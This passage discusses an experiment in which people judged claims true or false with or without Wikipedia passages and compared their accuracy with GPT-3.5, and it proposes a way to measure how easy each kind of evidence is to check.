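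Si and colleagues' experiment is a harder test for the theory, because judging a claim true or false is the same as answering the question. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims. People with Wikipedia passages were right about 73%, which was better than people without help but worse than GPT-3.5 alone. One reasonable explanation is that ten passages are too slow to read and sometimes lack the evidence, but this could explain away any failure unless researchers measure how easy it is to check an answer before they see the final result. They could ask one group to check answers using each kind of evidence, without seeing the AI's confidence or explanation, and record the group's speed and accuracy. If the theory is right, the evidence that this group finds easiest to use should also be the most helpful to a second group working with the AI.
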